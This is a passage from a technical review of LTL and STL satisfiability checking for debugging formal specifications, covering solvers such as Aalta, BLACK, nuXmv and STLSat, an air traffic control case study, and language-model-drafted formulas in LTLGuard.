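They tried 26 ways of writing the automaton for SPIN, and this time one was always the fastest. On 14 safety formulas (two of which are identical as printed), SPIN needed 122,663 seconds in total with this encoding and 225,133 with SPOT's automata. Compilation took about 6 seconds with this encoding and 4.5 with SPOT's, so the extra time hardly mattered. The speedup varied between formulas and was only 7% on one. The tests also used universal models with up to about 40 variables, chosen because they are large and easy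 to scale, so the result may not carry over to real designs.

### Building states with a SAT solver

Rozier and Vardi noted that a solver for propositional satisfiability (SAT) could replace the BDDs. Vardi worked on SAT-based methods with Jianwen Li and others from 2014, and Rozier joined part of that work, according to Li's *SAT-Based Reasoning Techniques for LTL over Finite and Infinite Traces* (2022).

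The first method is a quick test for satisfiable formulas. Li, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Fast LTL Satisfiability Checking by SAT Solvers*, reduce an LTL formula to a propositional one by replacing "next g" with g, and both "g until h" and "g release h" with h. If the result is satisfiable, repeating the satisfying assignment at every step satisfies the original formula. For example, "(a until b) and (c until d)" becomes "b and d", and a trace on which b and d are always true satisfies the original. If the test fails, the formula may still be satisfiable, so the solver has to search for a trace.

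This test makes some of the formulas in PANDA's benchmark trivial. A formula that nests "until" to the left and ends in pₙ reduces to pₙ alone, which the SAT solver can check with almost no work. PANDA had an exponential advantage on this pattern, but the test shows that the pattern is easy.

Li and colleagues put the method into their solver Aalta and added the new version to Polsat, a portfolio of whole solvers. Polsat became ten times as fast in some cases, and on random formulas the average speedup was 30% to 60%. No single solver was best on every benchmark.

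Aalta 2.0 uses the SAT solver for the search itself. In *SAT-Based Explicit LTL Reasoning*, Li and colleagues rewrite "g until h" as "h, or g and next (g until h)" and treat every "next" formula as an atomic fact. A satisfying assignment gives the facts for the current step, and the "next" formulas it makes true determine what the following step must satisfy. Aalta repeats this until it returns to an earlier state, and it accepts the loop if no "until" stays postponed throughout. It creates states only as it needs them, so it never has to build the whole automaton.

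For example, given the formula "always (eventually b and eventually c)", the SAT solver might make b true in the first state and postpone c. In the next state it can make c true and postpone b, then return to the first state. Both b and c occur in the loop, so the formula is satisfiable.

Aalta can sometimes prove a formula unsatisfiable after creating one state. Suppose the requirements include "always b" and "eventually not b". Aalta first checks whether b can be false now, which "always b" rules out. It then uses the SAT solver to look for a next state in which "always b" no longer has to hold. There is none, because "always b" carries over to every later step, so Aalta can stop.

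Li and colleagues tested the solvers on 7,446 formulas, half of them negations of the other half, with a limit of 60 seconds each:

| Solver | Total time in seconds | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Aalta 2.0 | 7,868 | 79 |
| nuXmv, K-liveness mode | 14,261 | 126 |
| nuXmv, incremental bounded mode | 24,769 | 376 |
| Aalta 1.2 | 31,208 | 450 |
| Aalta 2.0 without search heuristics | 31,554 | 455 |

nuXmv is a successor to NuSMV with newer SAT-based methods. The table shows that the SAT-based construction alone brought no improvement over Aalta 1.2. The gain came from the heuristics that choose the next state, including the conflict analysis in the last example. Aalta's lead was also entirely on satisfiable formulas. It solved 6,750 of these and nuXmv's K-liveness mode solved 6,700, but on unsatisfiable formulas nuXmv was slightly ahead, with 620 to 617. Forty of Aalta's 79 failures were Rozier–Vardi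 counters.

### BLACK and the current ranking

*SAT Meets Tableaux for Linear Temporal Logic Satisfiability* (Geatti, Gigante and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests a newer solver, BLACK. The tableau method BLACK uses, from *A New Rule for LTL Tableaux* (2016), builds a tree in which each branch is an attempt to construct a satisfying trace. BLACK writes all the branches up to depth k as one propositional formula instead of building the tree. It gives this formula to a SAT solver and increases k until it has an answer.

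Knowing when to stop is difficult if the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, with "(always not p) and (q until p)", a branch can keep q true and postpone p forever. The tableau's pruning rule rejects a branch when the same set of requirements has come up three times and the second repetition has fulfilled nothing that the first did not. This guarantees an answer for every formula. However, the part of BLACK's encoding that expresses the rule grows with the cube of k, which slows BLACK down on unsatisfiable formulas.

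Geatti and colleagues compared BLACK with nuXmv, Aalta 2 and several other solvers on 4,181 formulas, with a limit of five minutes each. BLACK did better than nuXmv's K-liveness mode and Aalta on satisfiable formulas but worse on unsatisfiable ones, and it clearly beat the older tableau solvers on both. Their version of the standard benchmark left out the negated formulas, so it did not test the part of the three-part check that finds valid requirements.

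No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to rank these tools, so any current ranking depends mostly on the 2024 results. Those results support using BLACK when the formula is probably satisfiable, and nuXmv's K-liveness mode or Aalta when it may not be. BLACK is weakest on unsatisfiable specifications, which are the ones that most need the check. For LTL on finite traces, a version of Aalta for that logic did better than BLACK.

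Recent work suggests the same. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) uses BLACK to decide, as a trace unfolds, whether a formula can still become true or false. These satisfiability checks took 62% of the monitoring time on average. On one benchmark, in cases where both methods succeeded, this method typically took twice as long as monitoring with an automaton built by Spot. The paper suggests that proving unsatisfiability is the likely cause of BLACK's difficulties on some problems.

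*Learning to Check LTL Satisfiability and to Generate Traces* (2024) reports that a neural network achieved average speedups of 186 times over nuXmv and 3,541 times over Aalta on large datasets. But the network only approximates the answer, so a formula it classifies as unsatisfiable may still be satisfiable.

Conventional solvers make mistakes too. In *SpecBCFuzz* (2024), Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues looked for bugs in 21 configurations of NuSMV, BLACK, Aalta and PLTL, an older solver. They started from 25 published specifications and added conditions that made the requirements conflict, such as "eventually request" for the request-and-grant pair. They then varied the formulas and compared the solvers' answers.

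They found bugs in 18 of the 21 configurations. Aalta and one mode of PLTL gave wrong answers, and BLACK crashed on some formulas. The other three were all versions of NuSMV using BDDs, the kind of tool that Rozier and Vardi had found reliable in their benchmark. Comparing solvers cannot reveal an error that they all share, but this is still good evidence that the older method is more dependable.

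These bugs also matter for portfolios. PANDA's encodings always agreed, so taking the first answer was reasonable, but a portfolio of different solvers can return a wrong answer if a faulty solver finishes first. If that answer is "unsatisfiable", there is no trace to check, so it would be safer to wait for a second solver to agree.

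## How the check has been used and extended

### An air traffic control protocol

Rozier applied the check to a real design in a study of the Automated Airspace Concept, a proposal for automating part of air traffic control that NASA was developing. Zhao and Rozier (2012), in *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol*, looked at how its three conflict-resolution systems work together:

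- The AutoResolver runs on the ground and handles conflicts 3 to 20 minutes ahead. A human controller passes its instructions to the pilots.
- TSAFE also runs on the ground and handles conflicts less than 3 minutes ahead. If less than a minute remains, it takes over from the controller.
- TCAS runs on board each aircraft and handles possible collisions less than 30 seconds ahead.

Engineers had verified each system separately, but nobody had verified the rules for coordinating them, which existed only in English. Zhao and Rozier modelled these rules in NuSMV, with three aircraft and 97 Boolean variables, and wrote two sets of formulas. One set translates sentences from the design document, to test whether the model matches the design. For example, they translated the requirement that TSAFE send an instruction "immediately" if the controller asks it to as "always (asked → next sent)". The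 other set came from conversations with the designers and covers what the system should achieve. For example, "always (alert → eventually not alert)" means that every TSAFE alert eventually ends.

They ran the three-part check on the LTL formulas with PANDA and NuSMV. Each check took less than a minute, while verifying all the properties on the full model took more than nine hours. They left out the requirements written in CTL, a logic about branching futures, because CTL satisfiability is much harder than CTL model checking. The complexity argument for the check therefore doesn't apply to CTL.

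Zhao and Rozier found no errors with the plain check, but they found one after adding the model's fairness constraints. If the constraint is that c happens infinitely often, the model checker tests "(always eventually c) → φ" rather than φ, and that formula can be valid even if φ is not.

The constraint was that "no alert" be true infinitely often, which was meant to separate one alert from the next. But this forced every alert to end, so the formula about alerts held whatever the protocol did. Zhao and Rozier weakened the constraint so that an urgent alert, with less than a minute left, could last forever. The formula could then fail, but the full model satisfied it. The mistake was in the model, so checking the formulas alone could not have found it. The remedy is to add "always eventually c" to each formula and each negation before testing them.

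The two findings that changed the design came from model checking. In one, the controller sends aircraft 1 a command just before TSAFE takes over aircraft 1 and 3. TSAFE sends a manoeuvre only to aircraft 3, so the pilot of aircraft 1 follows the controller's outdated command and may cause a new conflict. The designers added a "hold current route" command for such cases. In the other, a pilot who has just completed a TCAS manoeuvre carries out an instruction that TSAFE has since replaced. The designers added a notification that cancels the old instruction. The study is good evidence that the check takes little effort, but one error is little evidence of how often it helps.

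### Specification as the bottleneck

Rozier used this project in 2016 to argue that specification is the biggest bottleneck for formal methods and for the autonomous systems that need them. Preparing the inputs took over 100 person-hours, while model checking took less than 10 hours of computing. A follow-on study compared many possible designs for a more complex version of the system. Preparing its inputs took over 1,000 person-hours, while the 1,620 model-checking runs took 135 hours in total, an average of about five minutes each.

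These figures include the time spent on the system models, so they don't show how much went into the formulas. The figure of 100 hours also looks too low, because Zhao and Rozier spent about that long on interviews with the system's architects and about three person-months building the two versions of their model. Most of the time clearly went into human work, but the case that specification in particular is the bottleneck rests more on synthesis tools, which can build a system model automatically from a formula. These tools may reduce the work of modelling, but somebody still has to supply the formula.

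Rozier places specification debugging immediately after engineers write the formulas. They debug one set of formulas before using it to validate the model, and a second set before verifying the model against it. They can then reuse the formulas for testing and for runtime monitors, which watch a system while it operates. Finding mistakes early matters because, according to estimates Rozier cites, engineers introduce 70% of faults in the early design phases but find only 3.5% of faults there, and removing a fault in the final phases costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it early.

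A runtime monitor has no system model to compare with the formula, so it depends entirely on the formula being right. If the formula is valid, meaning true of every possible execution, the monitor can never report a violation. To diagnose a magnetometer, Rozier's monitoring framework R2U2 feeds the results of six temporal formulas into a probabilistic network that estimates which of five faults has occurred. One bad formula could therefore distort several diagnoses.

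### Time limits in mission-time LTL

R2U2 uses several logics, including mission-time LTL (MLTL), in which every temporal operator has a finite interval. For example, "eventually[0,10] p" means that p is true now or within the next 10 steps. Traces are finite too, since a mission might last only as long as a drone's battery. In *Satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL (MLTL)* (2022), Li, Vardi and Rozier explain that they wanted a satisfiability checker for this logic partly because a false alarm from a faulty formula could abort an otherwise successful mission to Mars.

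They proved that MLTL satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, even a machine that always guessed the right trace would need exponential time to check it. The difficulty comes from writing the bounds as decimal numbers. "Eventually[0,3] p" expands to "p, or next (p, or next (p, or next p))", and a bound of 1,000,000, which takes only seven digits to write, expands to a million nested "next" operators.

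The proof has two halves:

1. If an MLTL formula is satisfiable, some satisfying trace is no longer than the expanded formula. A nondeterministic program can guess this trace and check it in exponential time.
2. A short MLTL formula can relate steps that are 2ᵏ apart. This is enough to describe a nondeterministic Turing machine that runs for 2ᵏ steps, so MLTL satisfiability is at least as hard as any problem such a machine can solve.

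If all intervals start at 0, satisfiability checking is only PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL. This is because "p until[0,5] q" implies "p until[0,8] q", so when a solver has two copies of the same "until" with different deadlines, it can keep the one with the earlier deadline and drop the other.

Finite traces can also cause the three-part check to miss a contradiction. Suppose two requirements are "always[5,10] open" and "always[5,10] not open". Under the definition that Li and colleagues use, a trace that ends before step 5 satisfies both, so their conjunction is satisfiable. Adding "eventually[5,5] true" exposes the contradiction by requiring the trace to last at least until step 5. Adding "eventually request" to the request-and-grant pair is the same remedy.

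Li and colleagues compared translations of MLTL into LTL, LTL over finite traces, the input language of nuXmv, and the input language of SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to objects such as numbers and functions. The nuXmv translation was fastest when the intervals were shorter than 100 steps. With longer intervals, the SMT translation with the solver Z3 scaled best. The SMT translation treats p as a function of time, so "eventually[0,1000000] p" becomes "there is a number i from 0 to 1,000,000 for which p(i) is true", and the interval doesn't need to be expanded into separate steps.

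*SAT-Based Explicit LTLf Satisfiability Checking* (Li, Rozier and colleagues, 2019) presented a solver for LTL over finite traces that was about four times as fast as the next best. Even with faster solvers for the target logics, an MLTL formula with long intervals can become enormous when it is expanded, before solving begins.

### Mistakes in formulas that people wrote

Requirements for cars and medical devices often involve continuous time and measured quantities such as speed. Metric interval temporal logic handles continuous time, and signal temporal logic (STL) adds comparisons such as "speed > 100". In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos tested formulas that people had written in these logics.

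Dokhanchi and colleagues ran three tests on 87 formulas from a study of a graphical specification tool. In that study, 20 people from a university with little or no experience of requirements, and 10 people from industry who had worked with them, each received ten car requirements in English to formalise. Five formulas were valid or unsatisfiable, nine of the remaining 82 had a redundant part, and five of the remaining 73 were vacuous. The other 68 passed all three tests but were not necessarily correct.

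About 6% of the formulas failed the basic test for validity and unsatisfiability. This is more direct evidence than the IBM figure of 20%, because it counts formulas that are faulty regardless of any model. But most participants were beginners, so the rate among specialists could be quite different.

Specialists do make such mistakes. In a separate online survey, Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise the requirement that, at some time in the first 30 seconds, a car's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One person with a background in formal logic wrote "eventually[0,30] (speed > 100 → always[0,20] speed > 100)". This formula is valid, which means it is true whatever the car does. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment. Otherwise, the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds,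 and the implication is true at the start. The formula should have had "and" in place of the arrow. A user of the graphical tool made the same mistake.

Checking STL formulas takes an extra step because comparisons can depend on each other. If a solver treats "speed > 100" and "speed > 80" as unrelated, it allows the first to be true while the second is false. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore split the values into ranges that don't overlap, here "above 100" and "above 80 but not above 100". "Speed > 80" then means the speed is in either range. In the worst case, the number of ranges grows exponentially with the number of comparisons.

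Continuous time also makes the solver slower. Two of the vacuity tests took about 5 and 11 hours. Some formulas can be tested faster by deleting the time intervals and checking the resulting LTL formula. If "always" is the only temporal operator and negations apply only to atomic facts, deleting the intervals makes the formula stricter, so if the LTL version is satisfiable, the original is too. On eight examples, this was 36 to 333 times as fast. Rozier and Vardi's influence on the LTL check is documented, since Dokhanchi and colleagues cite their 2010 article and used NuSMV with a similar encoding. The redundancy and vacuity tests extend other researchers' work.

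### STLSat

In *STLSAT*, Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026) present a newer solver, STLSat, for STL with discrete time steps and bounded intervals. They built it after finding that STLTree, an earlier solver that two of them had helped to develop, could give wrong answers.

STLTree saves time by jumping over steps where it expects nothing new to happen. Zamponi and colleagues give an example in which p and q cannot both be true:

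- At every step from 0 to 5, p is true either now or two steps later.
- At every step from 3 to 5, q is true.

At step 3, q rules out p, so p must be true at step 5. But q must also be true at step 5, so the requirements contradict each other. STLTree misses the contradiction because it jumps from step 3 to step 5 and wrongly moves the obligation for p to step 7. STLSat jumps only when no conflict could arise in the steps it skips. The team proved the new rule correct and formalised the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

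STLSat can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the requirements that is contradictory on its own. In one example, the first requirement is that an irrigation system must reach a high flow at least once in every window of 31 steps during most of the run. The second is that the flow must fall to a low level within 10 steps of any high flow and stay there for 31 steps. The third limits the maximum flow. STLSat finds the contradiction in less than a second and returns the first two requirements as the core. The core isn't always the smallest possible.

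STLSat runs three methods in parallel: the step-by-step search, an SMT encoding that treats signals as functions of time, and another with separate variables for each step. The function encoding improves on the one from the mission-time LTL paper. Zamponi and colleagues also reused that paper's benchmarks, including 63 formulas from NASA and Boeing avionics. With a two-minute limit, their encoding solved 62 and the older one solved 46. But all 63 are satisfiable, so this result is weak evidence of how well the encoding finds contradictions. On random STL formulas, the new step-by-step search was slightly slower than STLTree, whose faster jumps could give wrong answers.

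No method was fastest on every kind of formula, so running all three as a portfolio gave the best overall results. PANDA's encodings showed the same pattern, but this is only a resemblance. STLSat's references include the mission-time LTL paper but not the PANDA paper.

### Formulas drafted by language models

Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, used satisfiability checking on formulas that language models had written. LTLGuard translates English requirements into LTL using small open-weight models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so that companies can run them locally and keep their requirements private. It works as follows:

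1. LTLGuard finds similar requirements in a collection of worked examples and adds them to the prompt.
2. While the model writes the formula, a grammar tool blocks words and symbols that would break the syntax of LTL.
3. A parser checks the result and sends any syntax errors back to the model.
4. BLACK tests whether the formulas are satisfiable together. If they aren't, LTLGuard shows the conflicting requirements to the engineer and returns the unsatisfiable core to the model, which tries to fix the conflict.

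Andresel and colleagues tested seven configurations on 70 requirements with known translations. These are the percentages of formulas with the correct meaning:

| Model | Model alone | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 68.5% | 78.6% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 31.4% | 67.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini, 4 billion | 24.2% | 64.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 7.1% | 40.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the worked examples, and the experiment did not measure the effect of the satisfiability check. Accuracy also depended heavily on which examples were used. On a harder benchmark of 36 requirements, Qwen2.5 got 75% right, but only 50% after Andresel and colleagues removed examples that had the same form as test questions.

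They tried the satisfiability check on only one set of requirements and five rewordings of it. The set combines the request-and-grant pair with "some request will be made", the extra scenario needed to expose the conflict. BLACK found the contradiction in the original set. In two of the rewordings, the model mistranslated "no request shall be granted" as "always not request". BLACK still reported a contradiction, but between different requirements, so the unsatisfiable core could help an engineer notice the translation error.

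For two other rewordings, one configuration translated each requirement correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". The combined formula is then satisfiable, so the check misses the contradiction. Having ordinary code, rather than the model, join the formulas would fix this. The test shows that the method can work but not how often it does. LTLGuard also does not build directly on Rozier and Vardi's methods. Its link to their work is that it uses BLACK, which its developers tested on a benchmark that included Rozier and Vardi's formulas.

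### Why a satisfiable formula can still be wrong

LTLGuard looks for contradictions, which is only part of the three-part check. Testing the negations would also catch formulas that are valid, meaning always true. For example, without any of LTLGuard's aids, Qwen2.5 translated "no message is left undelivered" as "always (next d → eventually d)". Andresel and colleagues count this translation as wrong. It is also valid, because if d is true at the next step, then d is eventually true. Testing its negation would have exposed the error without anyone knowing the correct translation.

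Most wrong translations are harder to catch. LTLGuard translated the same sentence as "always delivered", which requires a delivery at every step even when there are no messages. Both this formula and its negation are satisfiable, so the formula passes the check. The solver has no access to the English sentence, so it can't check whether the formula allows the right traces.

People make errors of this kind too. One requirement Dokhanchi and colleagues used to test a car's transmission is that the speed exceeds 80 within 10 seconds and the engine speed stays below 4,500 from then on. The formula they print is "eventually[0,10] (speed ≥ 80 → always[0,30] engine speed ≤ 4500)", which again has an arrow where "and" should be. It isn't valid, so it passes the three-part check, but any car that starts from rest satisfies it immediately. In 1,996 of 2,000 simulated runs, the speed didn't reach 80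 within the first 10 seconds, so those runs break the English requirement but satisfy the formula. Dokhanchi and colleagues' separate test for vacuous runs flagged them.

Zhao and Rozier's paper has a similar slip. When a conflict becomes urgent, the controller should lose control at the next step, so the formula should be "always ((urgent and controller in control) → next controller not in control)". In the printed version, "always" covers only the part before the arrow. That version is true unless the conflict stays urgent and the controller stays in control forever, so it allows the handover to happen far too late. It passes the three-part check too. Zhao and Rozier simplified the formulas for printing, so the one they tested may have been correct.

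The solver's traces can help an engineer find such errors. When the solver tests the negation of "always delivered", it might print a trace with no messages and no deliveries, which would obviously be wrong as an example of forbidden behaviour. But it might instead print a trace in which a message never arrives, and the formula would look fine.
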